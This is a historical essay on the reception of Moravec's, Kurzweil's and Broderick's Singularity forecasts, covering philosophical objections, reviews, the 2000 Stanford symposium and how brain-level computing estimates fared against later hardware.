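Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, estimated that the man in Searle's Chinese room would need about 50,000 years of work to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He located the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. To explain inner experience, he argued that people attribute thoughts and feelings to one another, and that a machine able to do the same could attribute them to itself, whatever anyone else believed about it. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected to this kind of view that, with a complicated enough interpretation, someone could find a mind in the moving particles of a rock. Moravec accepted this, but thought such interpretations were far too complex for anyone to work out, so the minds in rocks would never affect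 everyday life.

Searle answered that if the man can't get from the symbols to their meanings, neither can the whole room, which contains only more symbols. This mostly restates the disagreement, since Kurzweil and Moravec thought that enough symbols in the right organization did amount to meaning. Searle was more persuasive about "functional equivalence". His pocket calculator was better at arithmetic than he was, but it did not have the thoughts he had when he did a sum. Kurzweil's medical examples don't settle the matter either, because those devices serve a brain that is already conscious. Searle accepted that a machine made of other materials could in principle be conscious if it duplicated whatever in the brain causes consciousness, but he denied that running a program was enough.

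### Performance without understanding

The man in the Chinese Room gives excellent answers, so the thought experiment assumes that a computer could perform as well as a person. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires nothing more. A faster chip is still faster if the machine that designed it does not understand what a chip is. Kurzweil thought the Chinese Room was impossible because a competent questioner would soon expose anyone who did not understand the language. But if he was wrong, and machines can do everything people do without understanding any of it, that does not affect a forecast of what they will do.

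Besides gains in performance, Kurzweil forecast that people would live on as software and become practically immortal by keeping backups. Searle listed these among the most striking claims in Kurzweil's book. They depend on whether the software has experiences. If it doesn't, someone who moves into a computer dies and leaves a convincing imitation behind. Searle was right that growth in computing power is no evidence about whether it does. Kurzweil said that no objective measurement could penetrate subjective experience, so it is hard to see how anyone could check this part of his forecast.

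People's impressions are a poor guide to whether a machine has a mind. Moravec reported that Garry Kasparov had sensed an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue and worried that humans were secretly feeding it ideas, while the engineers who built it said it had no intelligence at all. Moravec expected that the people who best understood a machine's mechanism would generally be the last to admit it had a mind. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had the opposite worry. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) pointed out that a machine can pass for intelligent because the people dealing with it have become less so. Americans, for example, borrowed money they did not need in order to improve their credit ratings, which were calculated by simple programs.

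### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose argued that there were things a computer could not do. He began with a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any system of rules F for proving statements of arithmetic, a statement G that in effect means "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, G would be false. So if F proves only true statements, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

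A computer that does mathematics follows a formal system, so by Gödel's theorem there is a true statement that it can't prove. Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human mathematicians can use Gödel's reasoning to see that the statement is true. He concluded that their understanding could not come from running a program, and looked for its source in undiscovered physics.

The standard reply is that the reasoning proves only that G is true if F is free of contradictions, which a computer following F can also prove. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is free of contradictions. Nobody could be confident of this for a system as complicated as a human mind, and mathematicians do make mistakes. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a similar point with a related result. No computer method can tell, for every polynomial equation in several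 variables, whether it has whole-number solutions. People often solve such equations, but they can't guarantee to solve every one either.

Even if Penrose was right, the gap he identified is narrow. A machine that could never recognize the truth of certain statements about its own rules might still be better than people at designing computers. His argument could rule out a Singularity only if the missing ability mattered for engineering as well as for logic. Searle's argument, which Vinge had grouped with Penrose's, would not rule one out even if it were correct.

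### How much a neuron does

Penrose later suggested that the unknown physics might operate in microtubules, tiny tubes that help give cells their shape. Paul Hughes also had microtubules in mind when he criticized Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He thought they might raise the estimate by a factor of at least 100, which would delay Moravec's date by about ten years. If Penrose was right, however, no increase in computing power would be enough to produce a mind.

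Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish specialist in computational intelligence, answered Hughes in the same commentary. He asked why minds should depend so much on brains when all plant and animal cells contain microtubules. He challenged anyone who believed that microtubules compute to explain the behaviour of a paramecium, a single-celled organism, and prove the explanation by experiment before moving on to people. He added that an established set of equations already described the electrical activity of neurons in the laboratory very well. This is a good answer about microtubules, but it doesn't show that neurons are simple. Duch himself said that they were not on-off switches, and that researchers could simulate either a few neurons well or many crudely.

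Moravec had avoided this question by starting from the whole retina. The objection applied more to Kurzweil, who expected to get the software for intelligence by copying the brain. His figures work out to about 200,000 calculations a second for each neuron. If a good copy needed a thousand times more, his price curve would reach the new total only eight or nine years later. Moravec relied instead on very efficient programs, which made software the main difficulty, and he had no curve for predicting progress in software.

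### McCarthy and the missing ideas

John McCarthy helped found artificial intelligence in the 1950s and was later Moravec's doctoral adviser at Stanford. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and joked that the field needed only some theoretical breakthroughs from "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres quotes a 1978 version that called for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

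McCarthy still held this view in 2007. He wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". AI laboratories in 1977 had machines of about 1 MIPS, a hundred-millionth of what Moravec thought necessary. McCarthy reasoned that when a program needs an enormous amount of computing to do what a person does, its designers have not understood how the person does it. Chess programs had become champions by examining millions of positions, which he compared to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing instead of studying heredity. Brute force had not worked in the board game Go. Human players divide a Go position into parts and analyse them separately. Programs could not do this, and in 2007 they still played very badly. McCarthy called this a "scandalous weakness" that researchers would overcome sooner or later.

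McCarthy's claim that old computers were fast enough for AI is weaker than his claim that AI still needed fundamental new ideas. Nobody had written a program that showed what a 1 MIPS computer could do, whereas Moravec had tried to make a robot see with one. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in the 1970s, Moravec complained that computers were still 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at the things it does best. He thought the field had avoided this problem. But AI could need new ideas even if it also needed faster computers. McCarthy said that most AI researchers agreed with him that it needed new ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when machines would reach human level.

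McCarthy disagreed with Moravec's timetable. He thought human-level AI could arrive long after Moravec's date, or before it, since a good enough idea would work on the computers people already had. He also thought an AI might one day raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI.

Some readers of Moravec's book *Robot* (1999) were similarly cautious. The reviewer for Analog (1999) leaned towards Moravec but wrote that nobody could confidently predict or rule out such leaps from the current "infantile state of the art". Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, found little in the history of AI to support the thesis, though he thought it worth pondering. He described a commercial robot whose owners got rid of it after a month because it had blundered down a staircase in a marked no-robot zone. Commenting on Moravec's paper, Duch made the more general point that machines needed the right structure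 as well as speed. He wrote that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences a second its machines would perform, and not much had come of it.

### Lanier on software

Lanier wrote his manifesto against a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including the belief that Moore's law would improve what computers did as well as how fast they did it. He thought the "Great Shame of computer science" was that software hardly got better as computers got faster. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster, but it had to run overnight to do the same job.

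He gave several reasons. The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read them. Large programs filled up with old code that nobody dared to replace, and hurried programmers left more problems for those who came after them. Software was also brittle, in that it "breaks before it bends". And for many tasks, a problem twice as large takes much more than twice as long to solve.

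The last reason is that a faster computer cannot always handle proportionally larger problems. If doubling the size of a problem quadruples the time it takes, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem only about 32 times larger in the same time. If each extra item doubles the work, it can handle only about ten more items. Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint describes this pattern.

This limit is real, but it applies to people too. McCarthy noted that people often solve such problems faster than any general method guarantees, but can't do so every time. A machine could therefore match a person without overcoming the limit. The limit is a stronger argument against expecting a machine with a thousand times the brain's power to be a thousand times as capable.

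Lanier had also heard colleagues say that software would improve itself by something like evolution. He replied that in every example he knew, things that could change fast couldn't change much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to turn into owls. More than a decade of work on evolving programs had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general. He expected that if hardware kept improving and software did not, the world would eventually become "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone alive occupied in looking after computers.

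In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) attributed "engineer's pessimism" to people too close to current difficulties to see the trend. He invited Lanier to try a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He said software seemed slow because users kept giving it more to do, which is a fair answer to the indexing story if the new laptop held far more files. In 1985, a $5,000 speech-recognition program recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training, while by 2001 a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes.

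Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar bought doubled every year. Over thirty years, that makes programmers 32 times as productive and computers about a billion times as powerful for the price. These figures support much of Lanier's complaint, and they explain why Kurzweil did not expect people to write an artificial mind line by line.

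Lloyd Watts had already built working models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and a speech recognizer that used them could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, by about 2031. So even by his own account, the software might come some years after the hardware, which he expected around 2023.

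He also argued that the brain's design could not be very complicated. Without its repetitions, the human genome contains about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word. The rest of the brain's complexity comes from growth and experience. The genome's size puts a rough limit on the length of the instructions, but even a short program can be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one, and it works only inside a living cell.

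### Had AI kept pace with hardware?

Moravec's main evidence that hardware had held AI back was that the field spent thirty years at 1 MIPS and progressed quickly afterwards. He also described what the extra power made possible. At 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text with the help of hand-written rules for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon system called Sphinx II, with about 115 MIPS, could understand several thousand words from any English speaker, having learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

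Hanson doubted that these examples were typical. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought progress in those fields depended on computing power. They had chosen problems that they thought depended more on knowledge, and they blamed slow progress on how much a program would have to know. If they were right, faster computers would help much less with those problems. MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed blood infections better than medical students, illustrates their view. It came out in the middle of Moravec's thirty-year standstill, so some AI did advance on slow computers. But McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN had no concept of a patient, a doctor or death, and a faster processor would not have given it those concepts.

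Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had tried to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. He believed that most intelligence was unconscious and needed both a trillion operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether the collection of that knowledge would keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not claim that it would, but he hoped a large commercial robot industry would provide the necessary experiments and data, which were more than anyone had yet managed to gather. His date for human-level AI therefore depended on the growth of an industry that hardly existed, as well as on the price of computing.

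Moravec's evidence makes it easy to believe that slow computers had delayed some results, but it is weaker support for the claim that hardware was all that had been missing. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years. To show that only hardware had been missing, Moravec would have needed programs from 1970 that succeeded on the computers of 1997. Most of his examples were new programs on new machines, and researchers in the 1990s had better methods and more data as well as faster computers.

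His own experience shows that a computer's theoretical power did not always help. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the ordinary workstation on his desk.

Moravec replied to Duch by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while he estimated that AI researchers had been working with a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed. This comparison is a strong reason to think they needed better hardware, but a weaker reason to think hardware would be enough, since elephants have larger brains than people do. Moravec was optimistic about the rest because evolution had produced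 human intelligence by blind trial and error, in at most 10^18 survival experiments, while engineers could look ahead, copy what worked and sometimes check how biology had solved a problem.

Hanson thought the argument needed a proper model of how researchers and computers together produce discoveries. He pointed out that if any number of researchers could work in parallel without getting in one another's way, it would make sense to stop all AI research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. That plan sounds absurd because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, which take time to make whatever computers cost.

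Other forecasters allowed for the possibility that software would lag behind hardware. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, considered the two separately and still made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. Grace (2015) later asked what would happen once large projects could afford as much computing as the brain does. If the brain uses easy ideas, human-level AI would follow almost immediately. If the ideas are hard, hardware would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for them. If the search took ten more years and prices halved every year, the owners of the first human-level program could run about a thousand copies for what one would have cost when the hardware was first ready. A long delay in software would make Vinge's dates wrong, but it could also make the change more sudden when it came.

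## How scientists and reviewers received the forecasts

Most of what outsiders wrote about the forecasts concerns three books, because newspapers and journals review books more readily than conference papers. Broderick's *The Spike* came out in 1997, and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Moravec's *Robot* followed within two years. Kurzweil got most of the attention.

### The reviews

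Broderick (1997), in *THE SPIKE reviewed*, told the Extropians' email list that his book had brought him many radio interviews but surprisingly few reviews in the Australian press. He called two of the reviews "venomous and patronising" and published sarcastic replies to both. A former chairman of the Commission for the Future, an Australian think tank, had written one of them. A former politician then reviewed the book more favourably in the *Age*, one of the country's main city newspapers. This is Broderick's own account of his reviewers, and he did not say what the two hostile ones had objected to.

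Broderick's friends were kinder but still had criticisms. In *Review of "The Spike"*, Yudkowsky (1997) called the book "Wrong, but interesting and informative", which he thought was the best anyone could manage when writing about the future. He complained that Broderick spent too long on life after the Singularity, when people should be working out how to get there.

Kurzweil and Moravec had a much better reception. In *Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity*, an essay in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005), a volume in honour of the computer scientist John Holland, Douglas Hofstadter named Kurzweil, Moravec and Broderick as the chief writers behind a "curious coterie of books" announcing that humanity was about to produce its own successors. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought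 that serious readers would normally have ignored such wild-sounding claims. The writers' credentials and the quality of the places that reviewed the books made them hard to ignore. In January 1999 the philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed Kurzweil and Moravec together in the *New York Times*. By Hofstadter's account, McGinn was sceptical about their views of consciousness but accepted their technical claims at face value. *Scientific American* made Moravec's *Robot* an "Editors' Choice", and in spring 2000 President Clinton gave Kurzweil the National Medal of Technology.

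These honours are weak evidence that scientists believed the dates. Kurzweil won the medal for computers that helped people with disabilities, and an Editors' Choice only recommends a book to readers. McGinn, a philosopher of mind, came closest to endorsing the forecasts, but he questioned the claims in his own field and accepted the rest.

The best-known hostile reviews were also by philosophers. Diane Proudfoot reviewed Kurzweil for *Science* on 30 April 1999. *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* (Talbott, 1999) quotes her judgement that his blunders in history and philosophy inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future". Such blunders are a fair reason to distrust his judgement, but they are not evidence about the price of chips. John Searle's review that month was mainly about consciousness too. Three of the most prominent publications to review the book had chosen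 philosophers to do it, and the public argument was much more about whether a computer could be conscious than about whether the price curve would hold.

Reviewers who considered the dates tended to look at Kurzweil's record. A review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, pointed out that in 1990 he had correctly predicted that the internet would spread rapidly and that a computer would soon defeat the world chess champion. Killheffer (1999), in the *Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, also found the record remarkable. He was ready to bet that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain within twenty years. Kurzweil's book put this in 2019, four years earlier than his 2001 essay did. Kurzweil's two successful predictions were about faster machines and growing networks, so they support his hardware forecast much better than his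 prediction of a full artificial mind by 2029.

Killheffer saw this difference. He doubited that scientists could work out the brain's design as quickly as computers improved, and reminded readers that they had once expected to take holidays on the Moon. He found Moravec easier to believe, because Moravec knew from experience how hard it was to make a robot do anything useful and did not expect human-level machines until 2050. Killheffer's strongest objection to both authors was that they never explained why people would choose such a future. Vinge had already argued that competition would leave people little choice. Kurzweil used the same reasoning about brain implants, predicting that people without them would be unable to converse meaningfully with people who had them. This is plausible for implants that make someone better at a job, but less so for uploading, which might be of no use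 to an employer and which many people would regard as death.

### Ridicule and silence

The most contemptuous response came from A. K. Dewdney, a computer scientist who had taught at the University of Western Ontario and written a column for *Scientific American*. The *Ottawa Citizen* asked him to discuss Kurzweil's book with the science-fiction writer Robert Sawyer. In *On Ray Kurzweil's The Age Of Spiritual Machines* (Sawyer and Dewdney, 1999), the two disagreed from the first exchange. Dewdney predicted that the book would be remembered alongside the paperless society and a helicopter in every garage. Sawyer thought it was brilliant but too cheerful.

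Dewdney also had a technical argument. He had worked in AI, and he said that nobody had made any real progress in mimicking human intelligence since 1968, when Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that could hold a typed conversation about a set of toy blocks. Later researchers had built expert systems and other useful software that he called smart but not intelligent. By this definition, the speech recognizers and chess programs that Moravec counted as progress did not count. Dewdney's claim is hard to test because it excludes such results and he gave no example of one that would have changed his mind.

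He also said that Moravec and Marvin Minsky represented about 2 percent of the AI community and had no credibility outside their own circle, but he gave no source for the figure. John McCarthy was also giving his own impression when he said that most AI researchers agreed with him about the need for new ideas. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers in the 1990s about the forecast dates, and most of them published nothing about the forecasts. They may have thought the forecasts silly, or they may have had no reason to discuss them because, as Dewdney himself said, most of them were not trying to build a humanlike mind.

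Sawyer shared more of Dewdney's doubts than his praise suggests. He believed that Kurzweil had vastly underestimated how hard it would be to build a conscious machine, and he leaned towards Penrose's view that human thought is not computation. He still expected people to build artificial minds eventually, perhaps with a different kind of computer. He worried more about what would happen afterwards, because modern humans had completely replaced the Neanderthals and he saw no reason to assume that people and smarter machines would live together in peace.

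Talbott, a critic of computer culture, was more surprised by the respectful reviews of Kurzweil's book than by the book itself. He thought such a reception would have been unthinkable two or three decades earlier, and that years of using computers had made people more ready to see themselves as computers. He suspected that by the middle of the twenty-first century many would say Kurzweil had been right, because they would have narrowed their idea of the mind until a machine fitted it. This is a useful warning for anyone who scores the forecasts by asking people whether machines think, but it does not apply to forecasts about what machines can do.

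### The Stanford symposium of 1 April 2000

Hofstadter, who had been running symposia on AI for several years, wanted specialists to examine the forecasts in public. According to Wikipedia's *Douglas Hofstadter*, he held a first symposium on the new books at Indiana in 1999 and a larger one at Stanford in April 2000. The Stanford symposium was titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

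Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (Engelbart 2000). The announcement described the scenarios as surrealistic and often shocking, but said the books were "not the works of crackpots". The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Holland and Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The panel also included the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming. Admission was free, and Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's report, puts the crowd at 700 to 800.

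Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel. He did not want to spend the afternoon on whether a machine could have a mind, so he invited nobody who thought that intelligence required a biological brain, which excluded Searle and anyone who agreed with him. This was sensible for a discussion of timing, but the panel also had no economist or neuroscientist, although the forecast dates depended on how fast an economy could change and how much computing a brain does.

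Kurzweil and Moravec repeated their forecasts. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Kurzweil said that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would be at least as powerful as all human brains combined. Moravec began with a nearer-term forecast, a household robot with about 1,000 MIPS that would take a three-dimensional snapshot of its surroundings every second. He said it would have the intelligence of a guppy.

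Holland, who had invented genetic algorithms, thought the forecasts were far too optimistic. He said people understood very little about intelligence and would not get far without a better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without success, despite the obvious rewards, because the theory was not good enough. He also thought a lizard faces much more complicated problems than a chess player does. Moravec could have agreed with that, since he had spent his career on robots that struggled to cross a room. But he expected robots to gain such abilities once they had enough computing power, while Holland thought researchers would first have to understand intelligence.

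Holland also doubted that software was improving nearly as fast as hardware. Kurzweil had said that something similar to Moore's law applied to software too, but when Holland asked him about it, he mentioned only better tools for programmers. Kurzweil's own estimate of programmers' productivity a year later supports Holland. Joy got a laugh by saying that the size of operating systems seemed to follow Moore's law while their function stayed fixed. Broderick, who passed a *Wired* News report of the remark on to the Extropians, could not see why it was funny.

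Koza objected that machines still had far to go, citing the amount of computing his own experiments needed. He reckoned that the brain has about 10^12 connections, each of which can process information about a thousand times a second. He called one second of this activity, about 10^15 operations, a "brain-second". His experiments used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by making many variations, keeping the ones that work best and varying those again. They had begun to produce results comparable with human work when they used between one and three brain-seconds of computing. If an operation is one instruction, a computer that runs 100 million instructions a second needs nearly four months for a single brain-second.

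Koza's estimate of the brain's speed was ten times Moravec's and one-twentieth of Kurzweil's, so the three men roughly agreed on how much computing a brain does. Koza, however, was counting the computing needed to find a program in the first place. Kurzweil replied that a program has to learn a skill only once, after which anyone can copy it. This is true, and it makes a second artificial mind very easy to produce. But the date of the Singularity depends on the first one, and neither Moravec's formula nor Kurzweil's included the computing needed for the search.

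Neither Holland nor Koza gives a date of his own in the published accounts of the day. They had good reasons for expecting slower progress, but "slower" could mean 2040 or 2400, so nobody can score their forecasts against Kurzweil's.

In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Kelly answered no. He argued that new species rarely replace old ones. Most find an unoccupied niche, and he expected intelligent machines to do the same. People don't envy a pocket calculator for being better at arithmetic, because it is a different kind of mind. He thought AI would be more like an artificial alien than an artificial human. Kelly's rule describes most species well, but Sawyer's Neanderthals, who competed with a close relative for the same way of life, are an exception. Whether machines would compete with people in that way depends on what people build them to do, and Kurzweil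 and Moravec both expected them to do everything that people do.

### Joy's alarm

Joy believed the forecasts, was frightened by them, and wanted people to stop them from coming true. He had just published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a cover article in *Wired*, in which he wrote that he had long expected Moore's law to run out in about 2010. Progress in molecular electronics had persuaded him that it could continue until 2030, when computers would be about a million times as powerful as in 2000. (Doubling every 18 months for thirty years gives the same figure.) He realized that he might be making the tools for a technology that would replace his own species. Among the scientists and engineers who accepted the forecasts most fully around 2000, Joy knew the computer industry best.

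At Stanford, Joy named genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as dangers. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials, a great deal of money and large teams of experts. The new technologies needed mainly knowledge, so a small group or even one person might eventually use them to kill on an enormous scale. One listener remembered him putting the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. Joy proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, modeled on arms-control treaties and their inspections.

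Most of the panel disagreed with Joy. Moravec said that relinquishment could not work because the technologies would be so easy to develop. Merkle argued that a ban would leave people ignorant of the real dangers, would not stop anyone with bad intentions, and would lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented. Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly an offensive or a defensive technology, and the man who had driven 250 miles thought that Merkle dodged the question. Holland took a middle position. He recalled that the Manhattan Project had raised similar fears, and recommended setting up bodies to regulate the work and discuss its risks, to avoid irreversible mistakes.

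Kurzweil read out a fake press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all hardware and software development. The audience laughed. Within half an hour Kurzweil conceded that completely unrestrained development would probably be naive.

Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. Foresight was hardly neutral, since it had described Merkle as one of its own when it advertised the event. Hofstadter, however, told someone who asked him afterwards that he had heard nothing new.

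### The comparison with religion

Dewdney told Sawyer that Kurzweil's book had a "quasi-religious air". Its believers, he said, wanted eternal life in a virtual heaven, preached a doctrine, and gathered to hear the prophets of a new age. He wondered if it was an unconscious and somewhat perverted reflection of the Judeo-Christian tradition. Sawyer agreed that Kurzweil was an evangelist, but he thought the truly religious position was to place consciousness beyond the reach of science, as Dewdney had done when he cited the physicist Eugene Wigner and others on the role of the observer in quantum theory.

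The *New York Times* critic Edward Rothstein made the comparison more gently in his reply to a talk by Kurzweil in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). He retold a story he thought was by Isaac Asimov, in which a computer spends millions of years learning how to reverse the decay of the universe and finally says "Let there be light." Rothstein said he would be surprised if Kurzweil found the story implausible. He added that, by Kurzweil's own account, almost all past prophecies about technology had been wrong.

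Members of Vinge's circle had already raised the charge against themselves. Besides his remark about the will of God, Sandberg worried that the idea was popular because it fitted people's minds so well. Max More presented transhumanism as an extension of humanism, which relies on reason instead of religious authority. Broderick regretted that the forecast dates fell so close to those favoured by "the superstitious", and asked if the Spike was just a cargo cult.

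David Brin had developed the comparison furthest, in his contribution to the 1998 discussion. He placed the Singularity in a long tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of being through knowledge and skill. Marxists and Freudians had hoped to reach it by applying models of society or the mind. Others had put their faith in eugenics, in nuclear power too cheap to meter, in space colonies or, most recently, in encrypting every message on the internet. Brin noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which sometimes treats philosophers and nerds unkindly. He then said that he believed in a coming Singularity himself, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He meant that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a great increase in wisdom could save civilization. That danger is not evidence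 that a Singularity will happen, though it may be a reason to hope for one, and Brin's own history of such hopes should have taught him to distrust this reasoning.

The charge fails as a direct argument against the forecast, because the price of computing does not depend on what forecasters hope for, and people with religious longings can still read a graph correctly. Brin's list supports a better argument. If intelligent and sincere people have often expected technology to transform human existence, and have mostly been disappointed, the next such expectation deserves some suspicion. It is hard to tell how much, because Brin chose his examples to illustrate a type and did not count the technological hopes that came true, such as human flight.

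A definite date is also not enough to separate the forecast from prophecy. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers later settled on 22 October 1844. Their prediction was testable, and it failed. Moravec's calculation was different because it was based on measurements, so his date would have moved if computers had stopped getting cheaper in 1999. The comparison with religion is therefore weakest when applied to the date for brain-level hardware. It is stronger when applied to the promise of immortality through uploading, for which nobody had a trend to extend, and to the belief that everything will change at once.

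Wishful thinking also explains these forecasts less well than it may seem to, because some of the writers predicted the end of the human race. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, finds it more remarkable that they welcomed this end than that they predicted it. This objection concerns their values and would be just as serious if their dates were correct.

### Professional opinion after 2000

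Professional societies took up the subject about ten years after the books. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main electronics engineering society, published a special issue on the Singularity. Vinge and Hanson wrote for it, as did several sceptics, and Gordon Moore told the magazine that he was also sceptical. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the leading society in its field, held a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a coming singularity, but they wanted more research on how to keep complex systems from behaving unexpectedly. This is the nearest thing to a collective verdict from AI researchers in that decade, although it came from a small invited group and was not expressed as a date or a probability.

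Hofstadter remained a sceptic for years after his symposium. He spoke at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in 2006, and doubted that the Singularity would happen in the foreseeable future. He also hoped he was right. He told Tal Cohen in an interview that he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had come close to human intelligence in thirty years, because it would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes him as preferring a world in which computers were "still very very stupid".

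Hofstadter, who had not been persuaded by a rising curve in 2000, changed his mind in 2023 because of working programs. The post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes his astonishment at large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He would never have believed that deep thinking could come from networks like these, in which signals travel in only one direction. His surprise counts against Holland's view that progress would have to wait for a better theory of intelligence, since engineers had built the programs before Hofstadter, at least, could explain why they worked.

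Two years later the science writer John Horgan asked Hofstadter if he took the Singularity seriously. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), Hofstadter said he thought it "very possible" and was very frightened, though he could not give a time frame. In about 1993 he had written an essay on whether humanity's artificial successors would still count as "us", titled "Who will be we, in 2493?" A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering whether to change it to 2033.

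## Whether brain-level computing arrived on time and brought brain-level ability

Hofstadter moved his forecast date closer as he grew older. Moravec kept pushing back his date for brain-level computing during the first half of his career, and he explained why in 2004.

### How Moravec's estimate moved

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a mainframe computer see in three dimensions, and it was far too slow. He compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion (10^12) operations a second. AI laboratories had machines a million times slower, and colleagues thought his figure far too pessimistic. But the price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and a cent in 1970, and Intel now sold a computer on a single chip. In 1974 he estimated that an Apollo-scale project could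 connect a million such chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

No such project appeared, so he looked for cheaper ways to reach the same goal. He also raised the goal twice. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion.

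| Estimate made | Operations a second | Machine expected | Date expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | National project costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories received | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's date moved by more than forty years, mainly because he changed his mind about how much anyone would pay for the machine. Raising the brain estimate a hundredfold adds 6.6 doublings, or about ten years at 18 months each. Lowering the price from $3 billion to $1,000 adds another 21.5 doublings, or 32 years. Adding both to 1984 gives 2026.

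His forecast from the late 1970s was right about the hardware. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 ran a few trillion instructions a second, but none of them had a mind. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, his 1980s estimate for matching the brain. By then he had raised the estimate to 100 trillion. He had technical reasons for both increases and made the first one long before these machines existed, so they were not just excuses. But a forecaster who can keep raising the estimate can always explain why a fast computer is not yet intelligent.

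He changed the date again in 2009. Grace, writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, quotes him as saying that reductions in cost and size had slowed since 1990. A home computer had about 10,000 MIPS, and he thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

### What $1,000 buys

MIPS measure how many millions of simple instructions a computer carries out each second. Chip makers now usually quote floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which count additions and multiplications of numbers that can have fractional parts. A chip's FLOP/s figure also depends on how precise those numbers are. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits. Neural networks can work with much less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster.

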